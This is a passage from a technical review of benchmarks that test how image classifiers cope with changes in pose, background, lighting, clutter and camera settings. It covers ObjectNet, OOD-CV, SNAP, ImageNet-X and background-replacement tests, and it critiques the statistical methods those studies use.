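Barbu and colleagues started with a list of 420 household objects. They dropped objects that people can't easily or safely move, such as beds and fire alarms, and objects that few people own, such as golf clubs. They also dropped a few that caused confusion or raised privacy concerns. That left 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chose an object they had at home from ten suggestions. An app on their phone then gave them three randomly chosen instructions:

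- the background: kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom
- the viewpoint: from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees
- the rotation: one of 50 orientations of the object

The app showed workers how to rotate the object with an animation of a box turning into position. The box's faces were labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair. The worker then turned the object to line up with the box on the screen, usually to within about 20 degrees. The app showed almost no pictures of the objects themselves, because a picture of one chair might have led workers to look for a similar one.

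5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures showed an object on a screen instead of a real one. Others came from workplaces that employ many Mechanical Turk workers, so the same backgrounds would have recurred.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to tune a model. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which helps researchers find copies in other datasets. In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually near the centre with little or nothing covering it.

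### The drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40–45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. They don't specify that the drop is in percentage points, but ResNet-152 scored 29% on the shared classes in ObjectNet, so a relative drop of 40–45% would imply an ImageNet score of only about 50%, far below what such networks achieve.

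Unfamiliar image quality or camera type could also have caused the drop. To check, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its photographs. Accuracy on shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had typically added about 37 points. The smaller gain on ObjectNet suggests that unfamiliar image style doesn't fully explain the drop, although retraining only the last layer can't change the visual features that the network computes.

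They then looked at background, rotation and viewpoint separately. For each class, they ranked ResNet-152's accuracy from the best setting to the worst, then averaged the ranked results across classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

However, the ranked gaps are not main effects, because the best setting can differ from class to class. Suppose a model recognizes 40% of toasters in kitchens and 25% in bedrooms, and the reverse for pillows. The ranked gap is 15 points for each class, but the average accuracy over both classes is 32.5% in either room.

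Ranking also produces a gap by chance. A class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the room made no difference and the model recognized 29% of the objects in every class, the best of the four rooms would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points. Chance probably contributes less than this, because accuracy varies less in classes that the model nearly always gets wrong, such as plates (under 5% accuracy). But chance could still account for much of the reported gap for background.

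Barbu and colleagues add that accuracy on the better settings alone is nearly as high as on ImageNet. This comparison has the same weakness, because the model's own results determine which settings count as better.

### What random instructions can establish

Randomizing how objects are photographed makes shortcuts less useful to a model. In ObjectNet, a pillow is about as likely to be in a kitchen as in a bedroom, so the room barely helps a model identify it.

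Randomization also makes group averages comparable. The kitchen and bedroom photographs contain roughly the same mix of classes, viewpoints and rotations, so the effects of these factors should largely cancel out in a comparison of the two groups. The 18,574 photographs of shared classes, about 4,600 per room, are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy between two rooms to within roughly 2 points. This difference would measure the main effect of background without depending on ranking.

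Randomizing several factors at once doesn't vary one while holding the others fixed. Two workers' photographs of chairs usually differ in rotation, viewpoint, room and the chair itself, so comparing a single pair usually can't show which difference changed a model's prediction. Most interactions between factors can't be measured within a class either, because the instructions allow 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations and a class with 160 photographs has none for most of them.

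The randomization is also incomplete. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some objects are harder to rotate than others, so an object's pose is still correlated with its class. Workers also chose where in the room to put the object and how much else to include in the picture. If kitchens are more cluttered than bedrooms, the measured effect of the room includes the effect of clutter.

### Clutter and multiple objects

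Borji argued that clutter explained part of the drop, first in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and then more fully in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021). ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to show several. If a banana lies beside a toaster and the label is "banana", a model that answers "toaster" is marked wrong.

Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of shared classes and gave six networks only the part inside the box. Their accuracy was about 20–30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

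The gain was only about 10–15 points when Borji compared his cropped results with the accuracies Barbu and colleagues published. His results on whole photographs were lower than theirs, possibly because they combined a model's predictions over several altered copies of each image. The 20–30 point gain is the better estimate of cropping's effect because he used the same code for the cropped and whole photographs. Even if cropping added 30 points to the original results, Borji estimates that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

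However, cropping removes most of the background along with the other objects, and it makes the labelled object larger in the image that the network receives. The gain therefore can't be attributed to reduced clutter alone, even though the dataset was designed to control background.

Barbu and colleagues found the same 40–45 point drop in accuracy when they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. If the networks had mainly been naming other objects in the scene, allowing five answers should have reduced the drop, although a busy scene can contain more than five objects.

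Borji also trained three copies of a small network on ten classes from COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes: one on whole photographs, one on cropped objects, and one on objects cut out along their outlines. When he tested each copy on the kind of image it had trained on, they scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3% respectively. Surroundings can therefore make recognition harder even for a network trained on whole scenes.

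Some errors are unrelated to angle, room or clutter. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects he could identify only by reading the packaging, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets. Barbu and colleagues report that people score about 95%, but the figure comes from a preliminary test in which seven people named the objects in a scene. That is easier than giving the one label that counts as correct.

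### ObjectNet scores since 2019

Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing, and suggested that closing it might require large changes in how networks are built. Models trained on captioned images have since closed it. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these models, which were tested without further training on ImageNet labels and classify an image by matching it against written class names.

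| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 68.3% | 55.3% | −13.0 |
| CLIP, large | 75.5% | 69.9% | −5.6 |
| DFN, large | 82.2% | 74.8% | −7.4 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 82.5% | 83.0% | +0.5 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | +3.0 |

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, with one version of the model scoring 85.8% on ObjectNet and 83.3% on ImageNet. The higher score doesn't mean that ObjectNet's photographs are easier, because it covers only the classes shared with ImageNet, while the ImageNet score covers all 1,000.

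The original drop was therefore specific to networks trained on ImageNet. But training on captions does not guarantee a high score. The large versions of DFN and SigLIP 2 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet they differ by 8 points on ObjectNet. One possible reason is that the filter used to select DFN's training images was itself trained partly on ImageNet and may have favoured images like ImageNet's.

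A high average also doesn't show that a model has become less sensitive to rotation or viewpoint. Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by randomly cropping training images, varying their brightness and colour saturation, and flipping them horizontally. None of these changes shows the model a new side of an object. Part of the gain may come from better accuracy on poorly lit or awkwardly framed photographs, but confirming this would require a separate score for each factor.

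### OOD-CV: one unusual property per photograph

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate five factors: the object's shape, pose, texture and context (its surroundings), and the weather. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) They chose photographs in which only one of these factors is unusual, covering ten classes of object, including cars, chairs and boats.

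*OOD-CV* collected 2,632 new photographs by searching the web with phrases such as "car+hotdog" and discarding results with no unusual property or more than one. It added these to more than 10,000 existing photographs. It also divided an existing dataset so that the shapes and poses in the test images did not occur in the training images. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of new photographs to 7,983 and added occlusion as a sixth factor by pasting animals, plants and people over part of the scene.

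Both versions test a ResNet-50 that trained on ImageNet and then on the ten classes. The table gives its top-1 accuracy.

| Test photographs | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Unusual shape | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| Unusual pose | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Unusual texture | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Unusual context | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Unusual weather | 69.2% | 71.5% |
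| Occlusion | not tested | 58.5% |

Every factor lowers accuracy, but their ranking by size of drop changes between versions. In the first, context lowered accuracy the least (6.5 points) and weather the most (16.0). In the second, context lowered it by 18.8 points, the most of any original factor, and weather by 12.4, less than every other original factor except pose. Zhao, Yu and colleagues concluded from the first version that the classifier did not rely very much on context. Results on the larger set of photographs in the second version contradict this, though parts of the extended paper repeat the earlier conclusions.

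The likely reason is that some "unusual contexts" are more unusual than others. A boat on a trailer and a boat in a living room both qualify, and the measured effect depends on how many of each the search happens to find. The mix of object classes also varies. In the extended version, chairs and dining tables make up 43% of the objects with unusual textures but only 5% of those in unusual weather. If chairs are harder to recognize than trains, this alone would make the results for texture and weather differ.

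Besides classification, the benchmark covers object detection, where a model locates and names each object in a photograph, and 3D pose estimation, where it estimates which way the object is facing. In the benchmark's first version, unusual context lowered the detection score of a widely used model, Faster R-CNN, from 72.6 to 35.6 out of 100, a far larger drop than any other factor caused. For pose estimation, unusual shapes caused the largest drop, lowering the share of roughly correct answers from 62.4% to 43.5%.

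Zhao, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that different tasks depend on different cues. That may be true, but their classifier received only the cropped object, while the detector received the whole photograph, so the classifier had less context that could mislead it.

OOD-CV also provides evidence that some of these properties interact. In the first version, an unusual pose lowered classification accuracy by 11.4 points and an unusual context by 6.5. Both together lowered it by 24.5 points, more than the 17.9 expected from adding the separate effects. But unusual shape and texture together lowered accuracy by 22.4 points, close to the expected 21.0. The photographs in each group show different objects, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than changing the pose and context of a single object would be.

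AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each image, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the first version of the benchmark by 5.9 points for unusual textures and 6.0 points for unusual weather, but lowered it slightly for unusual shapes and poses. On the extended version, it still added 3.0 points for unusual weather but lowered accuracy for unusual textures by half a point. It made little difference for shape or pose in either version, as one would expect of changes applied to a whole, flat image.

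### SNAP: the same scene under different camera settings

*SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) compares photographs of the same objects in exactly the same arrangement under different camera settings and amounts of light. Neither ObjectNet nor OOD-CV keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed from one photograph to the next. Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed the scenes in a blacked-out room, with a camera on a tripod and two LED panels lighting a table covered in plain grey cloth.

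Kotseruba and Tsotsos were concerned about capture bias from camera settings, which has little to do with where the photographer stands. They examined the camera information stored with images in 13 popular datasets. Between 50% and 80% of the images came from cameras on automatic settings, so most were probably well exposed. But only 3.3% of the images had complete information, so the finding may not hold for the rest.

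SNAP has 100 scenes, ten for each of ten classes such as cups, ties and laptops. Each scene contains two to five objects of the same class. For every scene, Kotseruba and Tsotsos varied three settings:

- shutter speed, or how long the camera collects light
- aperture, the size of the opening that lets light in
- ISO, how strongly the camera amplifies the signal

They did this in light comparable to an overcast day and again in light comparable to twilight. After they discarded images that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained, about 375 per scene.

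Exposure is measured here in steps from the best exposure, and each step doubles or halves the amount of light. All 23 classifiers were most accurate within two steps of the best exposure and less accurate in darker or brighter images, especially darker ones. Within that range, eight of the top ten matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. Over all exposures, only two of the 23 had an average close to their ImageNet accuracy, and the rest were 10–50% lower. Some of that loss came from the objects rather than the camera, since models trained on ImageNet often failed to recognize modern phones, which differ from the phones in its older photographs.

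The largest models were much less affected. A convolutional network trained on two billion captioned images was still more than 70% accurate on images that were nearly black (five exposure steps too dark) or nearly white (eight steps too bright). Exposure affected the 16 object detectors more, and their performance began to fall within the well-exposed range. They did worse on bright images than on dark ones, the opposite of the classifiers.

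For the third task, 13 vision-language models answered questions about what the objects were and how many there were. Forty-three people did the same after seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. People averaged 66% and the best model 77%, but people did badly mainly on images too dark for them to see anything. On well-exposed images, people reached 89% and the three best models 77–80%.

Different combinations of settings can also give the same exposure. A slower shutter compensates for a smaller aperture, for example, and the two photographs look nearly identical. To see whether such small differences matter, Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped images of the same scene with the same exposure. They then calculated

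CV = standard deviation of the model's scores ÷ average score

for each group, and reported parameter sensitivity, the percentage of groups in which CV is above 1. For classification it exceeded 20% in some models and was nearly 10% even in the five best.

This measure probably understates the problem. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, CV exceeds 1 only when the model is right on fewer than about half of the images. A model that recognizes a cup in 4 of 10 near-identical photographs has a CV of 1.22 and counts as sensitive. A model that recognizes it in 6 of 10 is just as inconsistent, but it doesn't count as sensitive because its CV is 0.82.

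Because the camera and objects did not move, the changes within a scene must come from the light and camera settings. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between two ObjectNet photographs, but it covers only a narrow set of conditions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used one camera and deliberately kept the objects in ordinary poses against a plain background. Each pass through the settings took 40–60 minutes, or roughly 130–200 hours for all 100 scenes at both light levels. Photographing every scene from three viewpoints against four backgrounds would multiply that time by 12, which is one reason other researchers use rendered scenes.

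## Estimating factor effects from labelled photographs

The photographs in the ImageNet validation set vary in angle, light and background, but their labels name only the object. ImageNet-X, a set of annotations that Idrissi and colleagues collected, adds labels for these factors, so researchers can break down a model's existing results by factor without taking new photographs.

### How ImageNet-X works

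It is hard to say what is unusual about a photograph seen on its own. Annotators therefore compared each image with three prototypes of the same class, which were the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. They ticked every difference they saw on a list of sixteen:

- framing: pose, partial view, smaller, larger
- other things in the picture: object blocking, person blocking, multiple objects
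- surroundings and light: background, brighter, darker
- appearance: colour, pattern, texture, shape, style (such as a sketch) and subcategory (a different type or breed)

"Pose" also covers an object in a different part of the frame. After ticking the boxes, the annotator described the differences in a few words, such as "cow in water at the beach". One trained person annotated each image, and several people reviewed a subset to check quality.

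Two photographs rarely share a pose or a background, so annotators ticked these two factors for most images. To find the main difference, Idrissi and colleagues selected one top factor per image. They used a language model to convert the annotator's description and the names of the ticked factors into lists of numbers, then chose the factor whose list was most similar to the description's.

| Factor | Images with a tick | Images with it as top factor |
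|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Darker | 515 | 123 |
| Object blocking | 219 | 80 |

Which factor is selected as the top one probably depends on how people word their answers. Colour stayed the top factor in 47% of the images where annotators had ticked it, compared with 2% for multiple objects. When annotators summed up a difference in one word, their most common answers included "black", "white" and "brown", which are close in meaning to "colour", but few people would write anything close to "multiple objects".

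### The error ratio

For each factor, Idrissi and colleagues calculate

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) ÷ (1 − accuracy on all images).

Suppose a model misclassifies 10,000 of the 50,000 images, an error rate of 20%. If it misclassifies 119 of the 283 texture images, its error rate on them is 42%, and the error ratio is 42 ÷ 20 = 2.1. Dividing the texture images' share of the errors (1.19%) by their share of all the images (0.57%) gives the same ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the model's error rate on images with the factor equals its overall error rate.

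Idrissi and colleagues studied about 2,200 models and found similar error ratios across groups trained on ImageNet labels, on larger datasets, without labels, or with techniques meant to improve robustness. Most models did worse on texture, subcategory, object blocking, multiple objects and shape than on pose, background, colour and pattern. Training on more data raised accuracy across the factors, but the robustness techniques did not significantly improve it.

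A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory, meaning that it misclassified about a third of the images labelled with each factor, compared with 16% of all images. ResNet-50 had a ratio of 2.48 for texture. The training method made a clear difference in a few cases. For multiple objects, the ratio was 2.03 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.22 for a version trained without labels using SimCLR.

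Some of these factors have too few images to rank precisely. Object blocking has 80 images and an error rate of about a third, so chance alone could move its ratio by about 0.6 in either direction. Idrissi and colleagues are also inconsistent about darkness, which has 123 images. They list it among the factors that most models handle well, but in their appendix they list it among the weaknesses of both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

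The good result for pose partly follows from how the ratio is calculated. Pose, background, colour and pattern are the top factor for about nine in ten of the images that have one. These images largely determine the overall error rate, so the average ratio for the four factors has to be close to 1. A ratio near 1 for pose therefore means that images marked for pose are about as hard as average, and pose could still cause many errors.

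### Comparing ratios between models

In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) used ImageNet-X to compare newer models. Texture had the highest error ratio in all four main models. Averaged over the factors, the ratio was 1.45 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 1.19 for a CLIP transformer of the same size, so CLIP appears more robust.

However, the first model's overall accuracy was 85.5% and CLIP's was 67.0%, a gap that Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying each ratio by the model's overall error rate gives an average error rate on the marked images of 21.0% for the first model and 39.3% for CLIP. These are 6.5 and 6.3 percentage points above the models' overall error rates, so CLIP's ratio is lower mainly because a similar increase is divided by a higher overall error rate.

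Larger CLIP models fit this explanation, because their ratios rise to between 1.26 and 1.33 as their accuracy improves. CLIP may still have a small advantage. A CLIP version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had an extra error rate of 6.8 points at 78.6% accuracy, while a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels had 8.2 extra points at 82.9% accuracy.

### Training changes that help one factor and hurt another

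Data augmentation alters training images at random so that a model sees more variety. To measure how it affects each factor, Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times, changing only the strength of one augmentation and the random starting point. This gives stronger evidence of augmentation's effects than comparing 2,200 models that differ in many ways at once.

| Augmentation | Error ratio fell for | Error ratio rose for |
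|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | pose, partial view, pattern | subcategory |
| Colour jitter | colour, darker, larger | pose |
| Gaussian blur | texture, subcategory, colour | pose |

Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. As expected, this helps with unusual colours, but it also has a surprising harmful effect on pose. Idrissi and colleagues call such side effects spill-over and conclude that every augmentation they tested caused some unexpected harm.

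The error ratio can exaggerate this harm, because the ratio for one factor rises when errors on the others fall. Suppose a model makes 150 errors on 500 colour images and 100 errors on 500 pose images. The overall error rate is 25%, and the ratio for pose is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. If colour jitter cuts the colour errors to 100, the overall rate falls to 20% and the ratio for pose rises to 1.0, even though the model still makes 100 errors on the pose images.

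In ImageNet-X, colour is the top factor for only 12% of images, so this effect would be much smaller than in the example. Some of the harm to accuracy on pose images may well be real. Checking would require the error rates on those images before and after, but the published results are error ratios.

### What else can raise an error ratio

A high error ratio shows that errors and a factor occur together, but the factor may not cause the errors. Several other things could explain them in ImageNet-X.

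One problem is the choice of prototypes. A tick for texture means that an object's texture differs from that in the three pictures ResNet-50 was most confident about. Pictures that differ from those three in ways that matter to ResNet-50 are likely to be harder for it, so part of the association between ticks and errors comes from how the prototypes were chosen. Idrissi and colleagues defend the prototypes by noting that 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 averaged 99.4% on them. But this means the prototypes are easy for nearly all good models, so the same problem affects all the models' ratios and could make their weaknesses look more alike.

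Wrong labels can also distort these estimates. Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors that models struggle with. If 16% of the labels are wrong on texture images and 8% are wrong overall, a model that named every object correctly would still get an error ratio of 2 for texture, because it would be marked wrong wherever the label was wrong.

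*From ImageNet to Image Classification* traces many of these label problems to how people built the dataset. Labellers confirmed or rejected a candidate label for each picture rather than choosing a class, and they didn't know what the other classes were. More than a fifth of the images contain objects from several classes, so ImageNet shares ObjectNet's problem with multiple objects.

Capture bias especially limits the results for pose, because photographers chose every pose in ImageNet-X. ImageNet-trained networks have low accuracy on ObjectNet, which is a reason not to treat a low ratio for pose as proof that a model can handle any angle.

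*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) applied the same annotation method to about 14,000 pictures from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 54 countries. CLIP's top-5 accuracy (the right class among its first five answers) dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Texture, occlusion and darker lighting were most strongly associated with the drop.

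Annotators selected texture for 10.2% of the low-income pictures and 2.0% of the high-income ones, so other differences between these homes will tend to correlate with texture. Gustafson and colleagues ruled out image resolution, which had almost no correlation with accuracy. Label errors are harder to rule out, since annotators disputed the class in 18.1% of the pictures.

Their best evidence that texture itself matters comes from a model trained to depend less on it. Its top-5 accuracy was 0.8% higher overall but 4.1% higher on low-income pictures ticked for texture. Such training can change other things about a model too, but the gain was concentrated on the texture images, as one would expect if texture had caused some of the errors.

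### When dark images are also cluttered

A factor can also look harmful because it tends to occur with a harmful one. This is called confounding. Here are some invented results for 1,000 photographs taken in a warehouse where the dark corners are also the cluttered ones.

| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | 80 of 160 wrong (50%) | 80 of 160 wrong (50%) |
| Tidy | 4 of 40 wrong (10%) | 64 of 640 wrong (10%) |
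| All | 84 of 200 wrong (42%) | 144 of 800 wrong (18%) |

The model gets 228 images wrong, or 22.8%, so the error ratio for darkness is 42 ÷ 22.8 = 1.84. The upper rows show that the error rate is 50% for cluttered images and 10% for tidy ones, whether they are dark or bright. Dark images have more errors only because 80% of them are cluttered, compared with 20% of the bright ones. Better lamps therefore wouldn't help, though an owner who saw only the bottom row might buy them.

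The top-factor labels in ImageNet-X can't show the combined effect of darkness and clutter, because a dark, cluttered picture gets only one of the two labels. The full set of ticks records both, but annotators ticked "darker" for 515 images and "multiple objects" for 1,837. If the two were unrelated, about 19 images would have both ticks, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, discuss an earlier test of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used portraits of members of parliament in Africa and Scandinavia, and the programs made the most errors on women with dark skin. But almost none of the light-skinned women in these portraits had short hair, so the difference could have come from hair length instead of skin colour.

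To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated artificial faces that varied in chosen attributes, such as hair length or skin colour, and had people check the results. They then tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. Errors were again linked to gender and skin colour on a copy of the parliamentary test, but to gender, hair length, age and facial hair on the artificial faces. Artificial faces may differ from photographs in other ways, and the higher error rate for dark-skinned women in the original test was real whatever its cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data may help little if they all show long hair.

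### Choosing what to hold fixed

Statisticians can correct for confounding if they have recorded the other factor. In the warehouse, 32% of images are cluttered and 68% are tidy. If every image were dark and clutter stayed the same, the expected error rate would be 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 10% = 22.8%. The calculation for bright images also gives 22.8%, so the estimated effect of darkness is zero.

Holding every recorded factor fixed would be a mistake, however. In dim light, a camera may use a slower shutter speed, which blurs the picture. Darkness then causes some errors through blur, and comparing only equally blurred pictures would leave those errors out of the estimated effect of darkness.

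*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal graph to decide which factors to hold fixed. The graph has an arrow from each factor to the factors it directly affects. In the warehouse, "storage corner" would have arrows to "dark" and "cluttered", and "dark" would have an arrow to "blurred". Estimating the effect of darkness on errors requires holding clutter fixed, because the storage corner causes both darkness and clutter, and clutter can also cause errors. Blur must be free to vary because darkness causes it.

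The quantity they estimate is the average causal effect,

ACE(V: v → v′) = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)],

where V is the factor, v and v′ are two of its values, and M is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. E stands for the average. The term "do" marks the difference between finding and setting a value. E[M | do(V = dark)] is the accuracy the model would have if someone darkened every scene, while the accuracy on pictures that happen to be dark also reflects whatever else dark pictures have in common.

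An audit has four steps:

1. Draw the graph from knowledge of the camera and the scene.
2. Work out from the graph which other factors, W, must stay fixed.
3. Train a statistical model to predict from V and W how likely the vision model is to be right. Drenkow and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
4. For each image, keep its own W, subtract the prediction for V = v from the prediction for V = v′, and average these differences over all images.

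For the warehouse, the predicted accuracy is 50% for cluttered images and 90% for tidy ones, whether the scene is dark or light, so every difference in the last step is zero.

### Testing the method on simulated data

To check their estimates, Drenkow and colleagues needed data for which they knew the true effects. They generated ten random graphs, each linking five types of corruption such as blur, noise and low contrast. For each graph, they applied the corruptions to the ImageNet validation images so that the strength of one could depend on the strength of others. In one graph, estimating the effect of shot noise required holding Gaussian blur and impulse noise fixed.

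They measured the true effect of a corruption by setting its strength themselves, generating a new set of images and measuring accuracy again. They then estimated the same effect from the original mixed images alone. Over the ten graphs, the estimates were off by an average of 0.91 percentage points for ConvNeXt, 0.76 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for Swin, a transformer. The largest single error was 2.9 points. The true effects for ConvNeXt averaged about 7 points, so the estimates are accurate enough to tell large effects from small ones.

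A corruption's effect on its own can also differ greatly from its true effect in combination with others. For ResNet-50, mild impulse noise lowered accuracy by 29.1 points alone, but by only 6.3–12.5 points in the mixed sets. Lower contrast reduced accuracy by 14.1 points alone and by 23.2–28.0 points in combination. These differences may be partly due to the definition of the effect, which includes any corruption that the first one triggers further along the graph.

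Models with similar accuracy could have different weaknesses. In one simulated set, ConvNeXt was 53.4% accurate and Swin 55.8%. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for ConvNeXt and 8.3 for Swin, while lower contrast reduced it by 22.5 points for ConvNeXt and 17.1 for Swin.

In practice, nobody knows the true graph, so Drenkow and colleagues repeated the estimates with incorrect graphs. Adding up to four false arrows raised the average error by at most 0.04 points. Deleting up to four true arrows raised it by about 0.4 points. They conclude that the method tolerates mistakes in the graph.

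A less favourable explanation is that the estimates stayed nearly right because these images had little confounding to begin with. A graph with five factors has ten possible arrows, each with a 50% chance of being present, so a typical graph had about five. Deleting four of them removes most of the reasons for holding anything fixed. If there was little confounding, simply comparing accuracy with and without each corruption might have worked almost as well, but Drenkow and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also tested only wrong arrows, not missing factors, which are the greater danger in the warehouse if nobody has recorded clutter.

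They also applied the method to six models that divide a picture into separate objects, using rendered scenes in which light affected the camera settings. GNM and SPAIR matched the true object outlines almost equally well, scoring 57.8 and 57.5 out of 100, but the estimated effect of the lighting change was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR. These figures are less certain than those for the corruptions. SPACE was one of the two best models in the 2024 version of the study, but it ranks fourth in the later conference version, with a score of 36.1.

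### What the method would need from real photographs

All of these tests used simulated or rendered conditions. Drenkow and colleagues explain that public image collections lack the necessary records of camera settings, which agrees with Kotseruba and Tsotsos's findings.

For real photographs, someone would have to record every important factor that influences both the factor under study and the model's errors.

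Using a network's numerical description of each image in place of these records doesn't solve the problem. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026), which studies skin tone in advertisements, points out that such a description also encodes skin tone, so holding the description fixed biases the estimate. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a network to describe the scene and its corruptions separately, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well the network separates the two.

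The photographs must also include every relevant combination of factors. If no photograph showed the warehouse both dark and tidy, a random forest would still make a prediction for that combination, but it would be a guess based on other kinds of image. A factor's average effect also depends on the mix of conditions in the photographs, because factors can interact, so an estimate from one warehouse may not apply to another.

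## Tests that edit the object or the background of a photograph

A program can cut a chair out of one photograph and paste it into a hundred others. The chair's angle, shape and texture stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the model's answer, whereas they could with two ObjectNet photographs. A flaw in the edit could still explain it. The simplest tests only move existing pixels, while newer ones use image generators that can change a table from wood to metal or cover a street in snow.

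### Cutting out the object and replacing the background

ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate each object from its surroundings, then pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In the mixed-same version, the new background comes from the same class, so a dog might end up on another dog's lawn. In the mixed-rand version, it comes from a randomly chosen class. The difference measures how much a model depends on the background:

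background gap = accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-rand

Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges, so comparing them should remove most of the effect of cutting and pasting. The table lists results for five networks trained on ImageNet, from least to most accurate.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Original photographs | Mixed-same | Mixed-rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
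| 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

Even replacing a background with another of the same class lowered these networks' accuracy by 11–21 points, more than the background gap in every row. Without the mixed-same version, a researcher would have compared mixed-rand with the original photographs and estimated the effect of background at 19–35 points.

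Xiao and colleagues also estimate that classifiers need the background to recognize about 35% of the test images, because the classifiers get those images right when they are whole but fail on the mixed-rand versions. Some of those failures probably come from the cutting and pasting, so 35% is likely too high.

Networks trained only on photographs from the nine classes had larger gaps (13–22 points) than networks trained on ImageNet. A preliminary experiment found no evidence that ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of images explains the difference.

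An average gap is also a poor guide to the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background led a network to classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. These figures come from a deliberate search for misleading backgrounds, so they don't measure how often such combinations occur in practice.

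Training on randomly chosen backgrounds reduced dependence on the background. A network trained on mixed-rand images was 17.3 points more accurate on the mixed-rand test than one trained on the originals. Shown backgrounds alone, it scored about 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. But it was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) describes SI-Score, a set of images in which pasted cut-out objects vary in size, location or rotation. The rotation, like the tilt in ImageNet-P, never shows another side of the object. The wider study found that larger networks and larger training sets improved robustness to changed conditions.

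### Backgrounds that suit the object more or less well

Mixed-rand treats all wrong backgrounds alike, although a wolf looks less out of place than a fish on a lawn from a dog photograph. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested whether accuracy falls steadily as the background becomes less suitable for the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes using a program under human supervision, and pasted in objects from 918 classes.

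To measure how unsuitable a background is, they compared the new object's class with the class of the object they had removed. The last layer of an image classifier stores a list of numbers, u, for each class. The distance between classes i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) ÷ (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|),

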